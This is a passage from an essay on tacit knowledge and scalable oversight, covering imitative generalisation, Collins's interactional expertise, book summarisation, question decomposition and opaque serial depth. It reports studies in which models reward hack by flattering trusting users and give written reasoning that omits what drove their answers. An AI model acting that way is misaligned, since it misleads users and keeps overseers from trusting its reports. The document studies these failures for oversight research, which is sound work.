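Barnes acknowledged that explaining how to recognise a dog breed, her example, is probably much harder than showing someone a few pictures. She doubted that people looking for features they can name could compete with "non-verbal, unconscious pattern-recognition". Diagrams would help with dogs, since people are good at interpreting images, but she found it much less clear what would help someone understand instructions about how proteins fold.

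The text doesn't have to contain the whole skill, though. "Looks like a wolf" is useful only to someone who can recognise a wolf, and few people could say how they do that. A good z would rely on such abilities and add what the reader lacks. The dinner invitation is a favourable case because the local rule about long excuses fits in a sentence and the neighbours could say whether it is true.

How much a text can leave out depends on its reader. An expert translator needs only a remark about an unfamiliar idiom, while an overseer who knows no French and sees a few words at a time needs almost everything in writing. Christiano's security limit therefore makes z longer, especially for the skills that are hardest to write down. The text could instead contain examples, such as hundreds of translated sentences. A reader might learn the skill from them without a stated rule, but someone judging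 whether the examples are plausible would do little more than check that each translation is correct, and would not be judging what the reader learned from them.

Barnes's annotated network preserves more of the skill because parts of it can remain unexplained. Her example is a blind person who has to label the photos. A text would have to take them through calculations on individual pixels, whereas a network with labelled detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats would make the task manageable. The person would understand how the detectors combine, but not how any of them works. Ought's process-based systems involve the same compromise.

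### Prompts as a small version of the text

In 2020, finding z was a major obstacle. Christiano warned that it might be much harder than training a network on D, and Barnes noted that text has no gradient, so there is no direct way to calculate how a small change to the words would alter the score. They suggested having people propose texts and training a model to imitate their proposals. Pretrained models can now write the proposals themselves, and researchers use them to search for better prompts. Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompt-MII* that such a search takes between 100 and 1,000 model calls for each new task, and they instead trained a model to write the instructions in one pass. These instructions are short and written for narrow tasks, which is far from writing a library that condenses a large dataset.

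The closest experiment to Christiano's proposal is about what reinforcement learning teaches a model. When a model learns through training to reward hack, or exploit a flaw in the rule that scores its answers, the strategy ends up in the weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and changed only a written prompt. They used GEPA, a method that runs a model on many examples and scores its answers. A second model uses the answers and their scores to write a better prompt, and the process repeats with the best prompts so far.

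The researchers tried three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, simulated users asked about mistaken or speculative ideas, and the score rewarded agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice in the past. GEPA produced a prompt with instructions to check each user's history, confirm the suspicions of trusting users and correct sceptical ones. When models learned this strategy by reinforcement learning, it very rarely appeared in their written reasoning. Across all three tasks, most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described it explicitly. When the researchers had a language model delete those instructions, hacking fell and performance by the intended standard generally rose.

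A commenter on the post announcing the paper saw big similarities to imitative generalisation and knew of no experiments on it. An important difference is that GEPA optimises only for a high score, and a person judges and edits the prompt afterwards, so nothing steers the search towards plausible texts. On two of the three tasks, no prompt matched the score from reinforcement learning, and Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words. Showing the prompt-writing model examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. The remaining gap is limited support for Barnes's worry about what text can hold, since a better search might narrow it further.

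Another experiment used an objective with the same form as Christiano's. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, gave a small language model an answer a and searched for a question q that would produce it, by minimising

−log P(a | q) − log P(q).

Without the second term, such searches tend to find strings that make the model confident in the answer but look like nonsense to people. When the objective included that term and the search started from a plausible question and changed a word or two at a time, the questions were nearly as natural as real ones, and the model was only slightly less confident in the answers. Other search methods that started from random words still produced unnatural questions, even with the second term. A prior can therefore keep a text readable only if the search can find readable texts. The prior here was also the model's estimate of how likely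 a question is as a piece of language, which is a much weaker test than a person's judgment that a text is true.

In both experiments, a pretrained model replaced Christiano's human reader and sometimes responded to words in ways a person might not expect. After Biddulph and colleagues removed the instruction to agree with trusting users, advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs. A careful person might notice that the advice was odd, but would have to run the model to find out what effect it had.

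The prompt also leaves out whatever the model already does. In another task, the model had to link words into a chain and criticise its own work, though admitting flaws could lower its score. In an early version, the model often skipped the criticism before GEPA had changed anything, so the final prompt didn't need to recommend skipping it. The researchers then asked more firmly for criticism, and they suggest that such tests may have to start from a model that doesn't already hack. To test for all unaudited knowledge, the model reading the prompt would have to start with none, which rules out a pretrained model.

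## How much unspoken skill human text passes on

Pretraining can restore only the tacit knowledge that leaves traces in text. People's writing shows some skills often and others almost never. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied how scientists learn from one another since the early 1970s, offers a way to tell these skills apart. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it goes unsaid.

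### Why skills go unsaid

Collins calls tacit knowledge relational when it goes unstated for no deep reason, such as when someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out both kinds. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by living among its members. Collins sees no way to spell out this third kind, given what is known today.

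Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example of relational knowledge from the early days of a high-voltage gas laser. Many scientists built one from circuit diagrams and put its heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it, but the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied that group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, so its low inductance didn't hold back the sudden pulse of current. They could follow the habit without knowing why it helped, and scientists only later understood the reason and wrote it down.

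A language model trained on everything published before that explanation could have reproduced the circuit diagram, but following its advice would have produced a laser that didn't work. Training data now includes the explanation, so a current model can give the detail about the lead. Pretrained models therefore acquire relational knowledge late, and Collins and Thorne point out that science keeps producing more of it, because new habits of this kind appear wherever science advances.

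Most real skills mix all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins thinks machines could do much of a master baker's work, but could not judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable, because the people who buy and eat bread set that standard.

Collins's boundary around collective knowledge has not held up well as a forecast. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that Collins expected computers never to drive through traffic, because he regarded this as irreducibly social knowledge. Driverless taxis now do it in several cities. Lowney also says that Collins counts a bodily skill as reducible if a machine can perform it. If the same rule applied to driving, each machine success would move another skill out of the collective category, making the category a poor guide to what machines can learn next. Collins does say he is describing what anyone can foresee, not what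 is impossible.

Writers also disagree about why people can't state what they know. Collins holds that the physics of cycling is fully explicable and that riders just can't calculate fast enough to use it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues instead that tacit knowledge is structurally impossible to write down, so better recording tools and more computing power won't help. The disagreement matters a lot to anyone trying to write a rulebook, but less for pretraining, which in Cunningham's account needs only examples of the skill being used.

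Translation is unusually well suited to learning in this way because translators produce text, so every published translation is a sample of the skill itself. A cycling manual describes cycling but contains no samples of the skill.

### Passing as a physicist

Descriptions may still teach more than one would expect. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that someone can come to understand a practice completely by talking with the people who do it, although they can't learn to do it that way. They call this understanding interactional expertise. One of their examples is a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She was almost totally disabled from birth, yet by his account she spoke with complete fluency, even about things she had never been able to do.

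Collins and Evans admit that Sacks's story is weak evidence, since he was writing for another purpose. They also make the bolder claim that, in principle, no test using language alone could distinguish a person with only this fluency from a full practitioner. They didn't really believe this, so in 2007 they began testing blind people to find where the claim failed, and were surprised to find no limit. They have since said that it needs modifying for some conditions that affect early brain development.

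Collins also tested himself. Since 1972 he had followed physicists who study gravitational waves, and from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that he could talk about the physics over lunch but could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. In his first test, a physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists read the answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven of the nine couldn't tell which set was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

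He repeated the test in 2015 with eight new questions and more people. One question asked what sources of noise a detector avoids by being underground and very cold. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, so the highest possible total was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by specialists in gravitational waves | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
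|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in gravitational waves | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above professional scientists in the same department. The test was small, with four specialists as markers, and Collins organised it himself, but its result agrees with that of the first test. It supports the idea that someone who lacks the practical skill can acquire expert judgment through language.

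The last column shows that social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone between 17 and 20 points, so they could not tell an expert from an outsider. An overseer H who doesn't know a field would have the same problem with a pretrained model's answers.

Collins also found that this kind of expertise goes out of date. On the question about building underground, he thought he was right and the physicists were wrong. He reasoned that wind changes the density of the air, which alters its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but specialists had since concluded that the main problem came from tiny ripples in the ground, and he had missed the change. A model whose training text stops at a certain date can make the same mistake just as confidently. Collins could fill such gaps with a short conversation, and a model can often do so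 if someone gives it a recent document.

### Why good answers may not produce a working laser

A written test measures how well someone understands a practice, but not whether they, or someone taking their advice, can carry it out. A model could therefore outscore experts on questions about laboratory work and still give beginners no measurable help in doing it.

Suppose that building a laser takes five steps. At each step, a beginner knows what to do 90% of the time, and when they do know, their hands manage it 60% of the time. The chance of finishing is

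(0.9 × 0.6)⁵ ≈ 4.6%.

If the beginner has an adviser who always knows the right instruction and would get full marks on any written test about lasers, the chance of finishing rises only to 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. Researchers would need around 900 beginners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With a hundred in each group, they would most likely miss it, even though the advice did help.

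The result is very different if beginners mainly lack knowledge. If they can carry out a step correctly 95% of the time but know what to do only half the time, the same adviser raises their chance of finishing from about 2.4% to 77%. A test score is therefore a poor guide to practical help unless we also know where beginners tend to fail.

Test questions also come with the relevant facts already selected. In the workshop, a beginner would have to notice where the capacitor was and think to mention it. The early laser builders had no reason to think its position mattered, so they might not have mentioned it even to a perfect adviser.

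Amplification works through questions and answers, so a model's lack of bodily skill matters little when the final product is an essay, a proof or a translation. It matters more when the answer is a set of instructions for manual work, because splitting the question further doesn't give any copy of the model hands-on experience.

### Conversation and the written record

Collins acquired his fluency over years of meals and meetings. A pretrained model has taken in far more language than he ever heard, but most of it is writing. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that language models learn in a more human way than older programs built from hand-written rules, and writes that in some senses "language contains practice". But he objects that models do not start, as children do, by hearing language from a few people who agree on what things are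 called. He speculates that this is also how children learn what truth is. A model gets the whole internet at once, where settled knowledge and fringe opinion may differ only in how often they appear.

He uses this to explain why models can be fluent and wrong. Nearly everyone who posts in English writes it fluently, so a model trained on all their posts learns good English. He says it can likewise distinguish languages and translate between them. But many people who post about a subject don't understand it. When he asked an early version of ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one apparently didn't exist, and two had titles altered from other people's books.

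That example is old, and later models get many more such facts right. The explanation is still useful because it suggests that text passes on a skill well when most of the people writing are good at it. The skill of Dai's translator easily meets this condition for a language like French, because grammar, idiom and what a phrase usually implies show up in almost everything French speakers write, and most people who publish translations are competent.

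Text covers some of a good translator's knowledge less well. A family may use a private nickname never explained to outsiders. Teenagers in one town may have started to hear an ordinary word as an insult, and may use it that way only in speech. In a language with little writing, even everyday usage may leave few traces. A pretrained model would translate these as a well-read outsider does. Text also leaves gaps in the skill of being helpful, which is Dai's larger concern. It shows how people usually phrase requests and what they usually want, but what one person means by "soon" may depend on a history they share with colleagues and have never written down.

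Collins and Thorne think the gap is most serious at the frontier of research. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe work and decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations were circular, and the paper's hostility to relativity seemed stale. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking in small, closed groups that don't include language models.

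Part of this argument is not very strong. An unknown journal, an author with few achievements and a circle of mutual citations all leave written traces, and Collins and Thorne concede that a model might learn similar criteria from text. They reply that a statistical filter would also exclude new ideas, which are always rare at first. But the physicists ran the same risk, and one of them acknowledged the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein".

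Their case is stronger where the judgment depends on knowing people. In 2015, Collins told a physicist that he had found an argument very weird. The physicist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird given who had made it. Collins was reading the same emails as everyone else, but he knew only about 20 of the 45 people writing them, and often couldn't tell how seriously to take a message. A model that had read the whole archive would have had a similar problem. It might infer something about each writer from the replies, but people mostly make their frank remarks outside the emails.

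Recordings of conversations could fill some of this gap. Collins and Thorne expect models to learn from speech before long, though they worry about who will decide which conversations to include. They also doubt that listening to one group would be enough. Collins had listened to one group of specialists and still lacked the general physics training they had received before joining it.

Collins and Thorne then claim, much more broadly, that models seem to get cleverer because people have written more down, not because the models reason better. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a deliberately easy version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. About a year later, models succeeded. Collins and Thorne credit this to new text about the puzzle or to corrections by developers. But the later models also differed in size and training method, not only in the text they were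 trained on, so we can't tell from the improvement alone which change was responsible.

The claim also doesn't cover skill learned from sources other than human text. Collins notes that a neural network can become unbeatable at a game in a day or two by playing millions of games against itself. A system that can score its own attempts, as in a game with fixed rules, may develop skills that no person ever had. Self-scoring helps least with the judgments in Dai's examples, such as whether a sentence sounds condescending, because only people who know how the sentence sounds can score them.

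### Tacit to whom?

Philosophers have also asked whether language models can have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can, using a definition from Martin Davies. Under Davies's definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal mechanism produces all the behaviour the rule describes and the system doesn't store the rule as a statement.

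Two networks could both complete sentences about the Eiffel Tower with the word "Paris", one by memorising each sentence separately and the other by using a single mechanism for all of them. They behave the same on those sentences, but only the second has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Researchers can tell them apart by altering each network. Changing the shared mechanism in the second affects every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised sentence in the first doesn't affect the others.

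Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must mean something, inputs with a common meaning must go through a common mechanism, and those inputs must share some property that causes the mechanism to process them. He thought neural networks failed the last condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations need only lie close together in the network's internal space, as they do for words with similar meanings in modern language models.

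As evidence, Budding cites work by Meng and colleagues, who found weights that seemed to store particular facts and edited them. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in another city, the model also changed its answers to differently worded questions. With the tower in Berlin, for instance, the model would mention passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding calls this evidence convincing but preliminary.

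"Tacit" here means something different from what it means in the objection to decomposition. A translator's skill is tacit because the translator can't state it. A model can easily state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so that knowledge is tacit only for an engineer who tries to read it off the weights. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) places Budding on the opposite side from Collins and Thorne, but all three could be right, because a model may have a single, well-organised mechanism for everything it learned from text and still know nothing of what a group of physicists says only over dinner.

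Davies's distinction does matter for whether copied skill will extend to new cases. A network that had memorised French sentences would fail on a new one, while a network with general mechanisms could handle it. Those mechanisms may also be wrong. Budding gives the example of a system that learns from stereotypes that doctors are typically male. If a single mechanism produces that error, it will affect every question that involves the mechanism, as a similar bias did in the search about iron supplements.

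### Turning examples back into rules

If experts' behaviour shows what they can't explain, a model might study the behaviour and write the explanation for them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used 700 conversations between tutors and children in the first to fifth grades, each ending in a child's mistake. In one, a child says that 6 times 9 plus 2 is 99. A tutor could set out the full calculation or ask the child to find 6 times 9 first. For each mistake, the data included a reply from a novice tutor and a better one from an expert teacher.

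The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write down the steps experts use to decide how to reply. One version drew only on the model's training. For two others, the model was given tutoring conversations with both novice and expert replies. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had built from interviews with expert tutors. They recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave each person one of the four guides or none, and asked them to reply to five mistakes. The final sample was 456 people in five groups.

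Beginners who used guidance drawn from the conversations came closer to the experts' scores than those who used the experts' own account. Cho and colleagues found that this guidance captured especially well how experts word their replies, something people can do well without being able to describe. They say that success requires enough exposure to expert behaviour, so what GPT-4o had learned about teaching in pretraining was apparently not sufficient.

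The result calls for caution because GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and scored the replies, although the researchers checked its scoring against ratings from experienced tutors. The scores measured how useful, caring and human the replies seemed, not whether a child learned anything. Guidance that narrows a gap may also leave out much of the skill.

The study also doesn't show that anyone could learn to tutor from explicit rules alone, because every group, including the one without a guide, first saw the same three conversations with expert replies. It shows only what the rules add for someone who has already seen good examples.

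Still, the result weakens one reading of Polanyi's remark, that if an expert can't state a skill, nobody can. An observer with enough examples may be able to put part of it into words. This is encouraging for Christiano's plan to write learned knowledge down, but less so for his limited overseer, who couldn't read even one of these short tutoring exchanges as a whole.

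## Whether small steps limit what a pretrained model draws on

A model with weights θ gives answer a to a question q about a passage c with probability p_θ(a | q, c). Decomposing the question into narrow subquestions shortens c and simplifies q, but it doesn't change θ, which holds what the model has already learned.

Suppose a system summarises *Pride and Prejudice* one chapter at a time. One model call receives only the chapter in which Wickham tells Elizabeth Bennet that Mr Darcy cheated him out of a post in the church. Nothing in the chapter proves Wickham wrong, so a first-time reader would probably report that Darcy has behaved badly. A model that learned the plot in pretraining may write that Wickham is lying, even though Elizabeth doesn't discover this until much later.

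Bayes' rule shows why a shorter passage doesn't help:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence in the passage.

A newcomer might start with odds of 1 to 4 that Wickham is lying. If he is convincing enough to halve those odds, the newcomer ends at 1 to 8, or about an 11% chance that he is lying. A model that recognises the novel might start at 999 to 1, and halving those odds still leaves it more than 99% sure that he is lying. A shorter passage usually contains less evidence, so the answer depends more on what the model believed beforehand.

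A passage can also be too short for the model to recognise. If a call receives one sentence about a broken promise, with no names, the model can't use its memory of the novel. Christiano's limited overseer would get some of this protection, because its subquestions are meant to reveal little about the original question. The model would still have general expectations, for example that charming strangers in novels are often dishonest.

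An overseer can't easily tell which books a model has stored. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports how much of several novels researchers could get Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce almost word for word. In the best of nine settings, they obtained 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* and 95.5% of *1984*, but only 2% of *Beloved* and 0.1% of *Catch-22*, though all four novels are famous. The low figures don't show that the model learned nothing about those books, since it could have learned how a novel ends without being able to recite it.

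The version of a text that a model has memorized may differ from the overseer's copy. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes a line in a model's recalled text of a Harry Potter novel that didn't match the researchers' copy. They traced the line, which had looked invented, to editions printed before 2004. The publisher had changed it because it was inconsistent with later books in the series.

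### Summarising books with GPT-3

OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, tried something close to amplification on whole novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, started from pretrained GPT-3 models, which could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. An ordinary program did the splitting:

1. The program cut a book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each.
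2. The model summarised each passage. It also read as many of the preceding summaries as would fit.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the result.
4. The process usually continued for two more levels, until one summary covered the whole book.

People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to write the kind of summaries people preferred. The raters judged each summary only against the text the model had received at that step. This saved time, because reading and summarising a whole book took a person over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one small task.

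The training books came from GPT-3's pretraining data, so Wu and colleagues tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too new for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% a 5, but on average they were much worse than human summaries. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

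Choosing new books prevented the model from drawing on memories of those books, but it could still draw on other knowledge of their subjects. *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes* is a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and the model's summary included characters from the trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. The list also contained *Midnight Sun*, which retells *Twilight* from another character's point of view, and *Ready Player Two*, a sequel. The six non-fiction books were all among the eleven with the highest-rated summaries. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of summarising stories, which is probably part of the reason, but GPT-3 had presumably also read a lot about Obama and Winston Churchill, the subjects of two of the six.

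The researchers also renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book. The model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although the villain now had a different name. In a *Star Wars* story, it used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which the passage didn't mention. Both this correct addition and the mistaken extra characters in the prequel came from pretraining.

The tree of summaries makes such additions easier to find. A reader can trace a fact in the final summary back through the levels to the original text, and a name that isn't in that text must have come from somewhere else. Emphasis is much harder to trace. If a model gives Wickham's story three sentences because it knows he will matter later, each may still be accurate and have a source in the chapter.

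GPT-3's memory also undermined a test of how useful the summaries were. Wu and colleagues gave the summaries to a model that answered questions about books and film scripts. When they used GPT-3 as that model, its largest version, given no summary at all, beat the best published results on every measure but one, where it came very close. The questions were about Wikipedia's plot summaries, many of which GPT-3 had probably read. A correct answer about a well-known book was therefore no evidence that the model had used the text it was given.

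Working from small passages still led to errors. In one scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model had too little of the chapter to understand this and reported a proposal of marriage. Even with the context hidden, it drew on pretraining, filling the gap with a common meaning of the phrase. Whatever it had learned about the novel didn't prevent the mistake.

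### Answering subquestions in isolation

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports a more direct test of isolation. The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, studied whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks to a chat model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

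They compared three ways of reasoning. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning in one continuous text. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers, but still in one text, so every step has all the earlier text in context. In factored decomposition, separate calls answer the subquestions, each with only its own subquestion in context. The model then puts these answers into later subquestions that need them, and repeats this until it has enough information. A final call contains the original question and all the subanswers.

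For example, the model has to determine whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. One call gives 1996 for The Shins, another gives 2004 for Paramore, and the final call compares the dates.

The researchers tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it, and having the user suggest a wrong answer. If the model relies on its written reasoning, cutting it short or inserting mistakes should often change the answer. If the user's suggestion sways the model but never appears in the reasoning, the reasoning omits something that influenced the answer.

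| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

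Factored decomposition did best on all three faithfulness tests but was less accurate than chain of thought. With worked examples and no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% right. Chain of thought raised this by 6.3 points and factored decomposition by 2.1, so isolating the calls lost two thirds of the gain.

Some of that loss came from subquestions that made no sense on their own. The model sometimes repeated such a question instead of rewording it, and still got no answer. In other cases, the subanswers supported more than one option, and the final call picked one without explanation.

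Isolation reduces the influence of the user's suggestion because the calls that answer subquestions don't include it. The suggestion remains in context when the model writes the subquestions and gives the final answer, which may explain why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points.

None of these tests shows where a subanswer comes from. In the example of the two bands, no call receives a document, so the model recalls both dates from its weights. If it had learned a wrong date, the final answer could follow from the written reasoning, pass every test of faithfulness, and still be wrong. Anyone can look up when a band formed, but in the earlier example of the iron trials, a mistaken idea of which patients are similar would be harder to catch, because every isolated call would apply it.

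### What written reasoning leaves out

The tests with wrong suggestions also give a rough estimate of how often written reasoning omits what drove the answer. The researchers never saw a suggestion mentioned in the model's reasoning. With chain of thought, accuracy fell by 21.3 points, so the suggestion must have turned correct answers into wrong ones on at least about a fifth of the questions. With factored decomposition, the minimum is about 9%. Turpin and colleagues, who devised this kind of test, had found that models' reasoning also justified answers biased against demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

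These rates apply to one model from 2023 and one kind of cue, so they aren't estimates for current models. But the omission still appeared in Biddulph and colleagues' 2026 experiments, where models that had learned to flatter trusting users very rarely mentioned this in their reasoning.

Feedback on each step can at least make the steps correct. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* compares this with feedback on final answers alone, using school-level maths problems. The two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but to get correct steps, the researchers needed feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among correct answers, they reduced the share with faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%. When a written step is wrong but the answer is right, the model may have reached the answer in some other way.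 Correcting the step removes the visible sign of this, but the model may still be reaching the answer in another way and writing the steps to justify it.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. This is a problem for decomposition, which splits a question to make each part easy. A model can often answer an easy question correctly without writing anything down, so people can see how the parts fit together but have less evidence about how the model answered each one.

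### How far a model can get without writing

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, each using the results of the one below. If a calculation needs a longer chain of dependent steps than the stack allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this argument precise by measuring the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without an interpretable intermediate step such as written reasoning. They calculated upper limits on this length for Google's Gemma 3 models. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, likewise concludes that a model's depth strictly limits how many reasoning steps it can do internally.

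Models may not learn to use all of that depth. Xu and colleagues tested this with puzzles laid out like a hub with several corridors of equal length. Each puzzle shows which rooms are connected and which room is the destination, and the model has to name the first room to enter. All the corridors look alike from the hub, so the model has to trace the route between the hub and the destination, and each extra room adds a step.

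A small network trained from scratch learned to solve puzzles of up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with examples in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off. These figures are based on a lenient standard, since a model passed at each length if it did detectably better than chance. Larger models mainly got better at handling more corridors, not longer ones. Models taught to write out the route solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

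The main obstacle for the models was discovering the method. Models that trained only on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some that trained on five-step puzzles could solve eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues, who trained small transformers on a mix of easy and hard puzzles and got them to handle at least 15 steps in a single pass.

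Distillation in amplification provides a similar mixture, since the student learns simple subquestions before harder ones. In the 2018 experiments, the student learned to answer the shuffle questions in a single call this way. Xu and colleagues likewise trained a small transformer to use a strategy without writing it out, after it had learned to do so in writing. It then solved six-step puzzles with two corridors perfectly, though this didn't fully extend to more complex puzzles. Distillation may therefore teach a model to do in a single pass, without writing out the steps, what it would not have discovered from final answers alone.

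What a model learned in pretraining also makes unwritten reasoning easier. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes tests in which researchers taught models invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Without writing out the steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one of the facts was a real one they already knew. For example, a model taught that a fictional woman's favourite composer is Chopin may be able to say at once that her favourite composer was born in Poland. In amplification, a model could in the same way combine something the overseer has just taught it with knowledge that nobody has checked.

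Such tests are easy to misread, because a model may have memorised the connection between the start of a question and its answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" only because her name and that country often appear together. The paper therefore excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text.

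Researchers also measure unwritten reasoning by how long the same task takes a person. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, without writing out any reasoning, gets about half of the tasks right that take a person about three minutes. That task length had doubled roughly once a year, although the data were consistent with doubling times from 167 to 691 days. In an earlier test on maths problems, Redwood Research estimated 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but relied on the model's own guesses of how long people would take.

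The three-minute figure is out of date for the strongest models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's newer model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and cites an estimate of 30 minutes for maths from the UK's AI Security Institute. On the earlier trend, going from three minutes to that range would have taken about two to four years. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved most of the tasks and too few of them were long. Astra was also much better at tasks that need several dependent steps, including chains of look-ups, so the seven-step limit that Xu and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 may not hold for it.

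Minutes of human time don't translate directly into reasoning steps. A person might spend ten minutes remembering or looking up something that a model recalls immediately. A longer time horizon can therefore reflect more knowledge, faster calculation or longer chains of reasoning.

### What small steps still do for current models

Small steps still protect current models from some influences. An isolated call can't follow a user's suggestion that isn't in its input, and it can't copy another call's mistake unless its input includes that mistake. Calls can communicate only through written answers, which people can read. These protections depend on how developers build the system, so they don't disappear when the model improves.

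But small steps no longer reliably keep the reasoning inside each call small. A simple question goes through the same layers as a difficult one, and a smaller task doesn't make the model less capable. Saunders's high-bandwidth overseer has at least 15 minutes for each question. If the estimate for Astra is roughly right, the model could do some of that overseer's work in one call without writing down any intermediate steps. Astra's scores don't show, though, that it does extra reasoning when nobody asks for it.

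Small steps were always a weak limit on the knowledge a model can use. A transformer's depth restricts how many steps can depend on one another, but a single layer can draw on a very large number of associations at once. Recognising Voldemort, noticing that a note sounds cold, or treating men as the standard case in medicine probably takes few steps. A limit of five or seven steps therefore gives some reassurance about elaborate hidden plans, but very little about hidden assumptions. Ought's argument for dividing work into steps that people understand has the same gap.

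The copies can also share an assumption without communicating. If separate calls summarise separate chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*, each may treat Wickham as a liar from his first appearance. Someone reading the summaries might take this agreement as independent confirmation, although all the calls used the same weights.

Future designs could also weaken the limit on unwritten steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a related measure that developers can calculate before training a model. This measure would probably grow slowly as standard transformers get bigger, but could increase greatly in models that reason in internal states instead of words. Ordinary distillation and reinforcement learning don't change it, though they can change how much of the available depth a model learns to use.

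Developers can test how much an answer depends on the passage by removing it, as Wu and colleagues in effect did when they had GPT-3 answer questions without a summary. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the passage, though it may have used it. Changing the passage, as Byun suggests, is a stronger test if the new version contradicts what the model learned in training, as the new names in Harry Potter did. If the model still answers "Voldemort", its training has overridden the text. These tests work well for names and facts, but it is harder to write a passage that contradicts a sense of tone or similarity. Even when the tests show that an answer came from the weights, they don't show whether it is correct.

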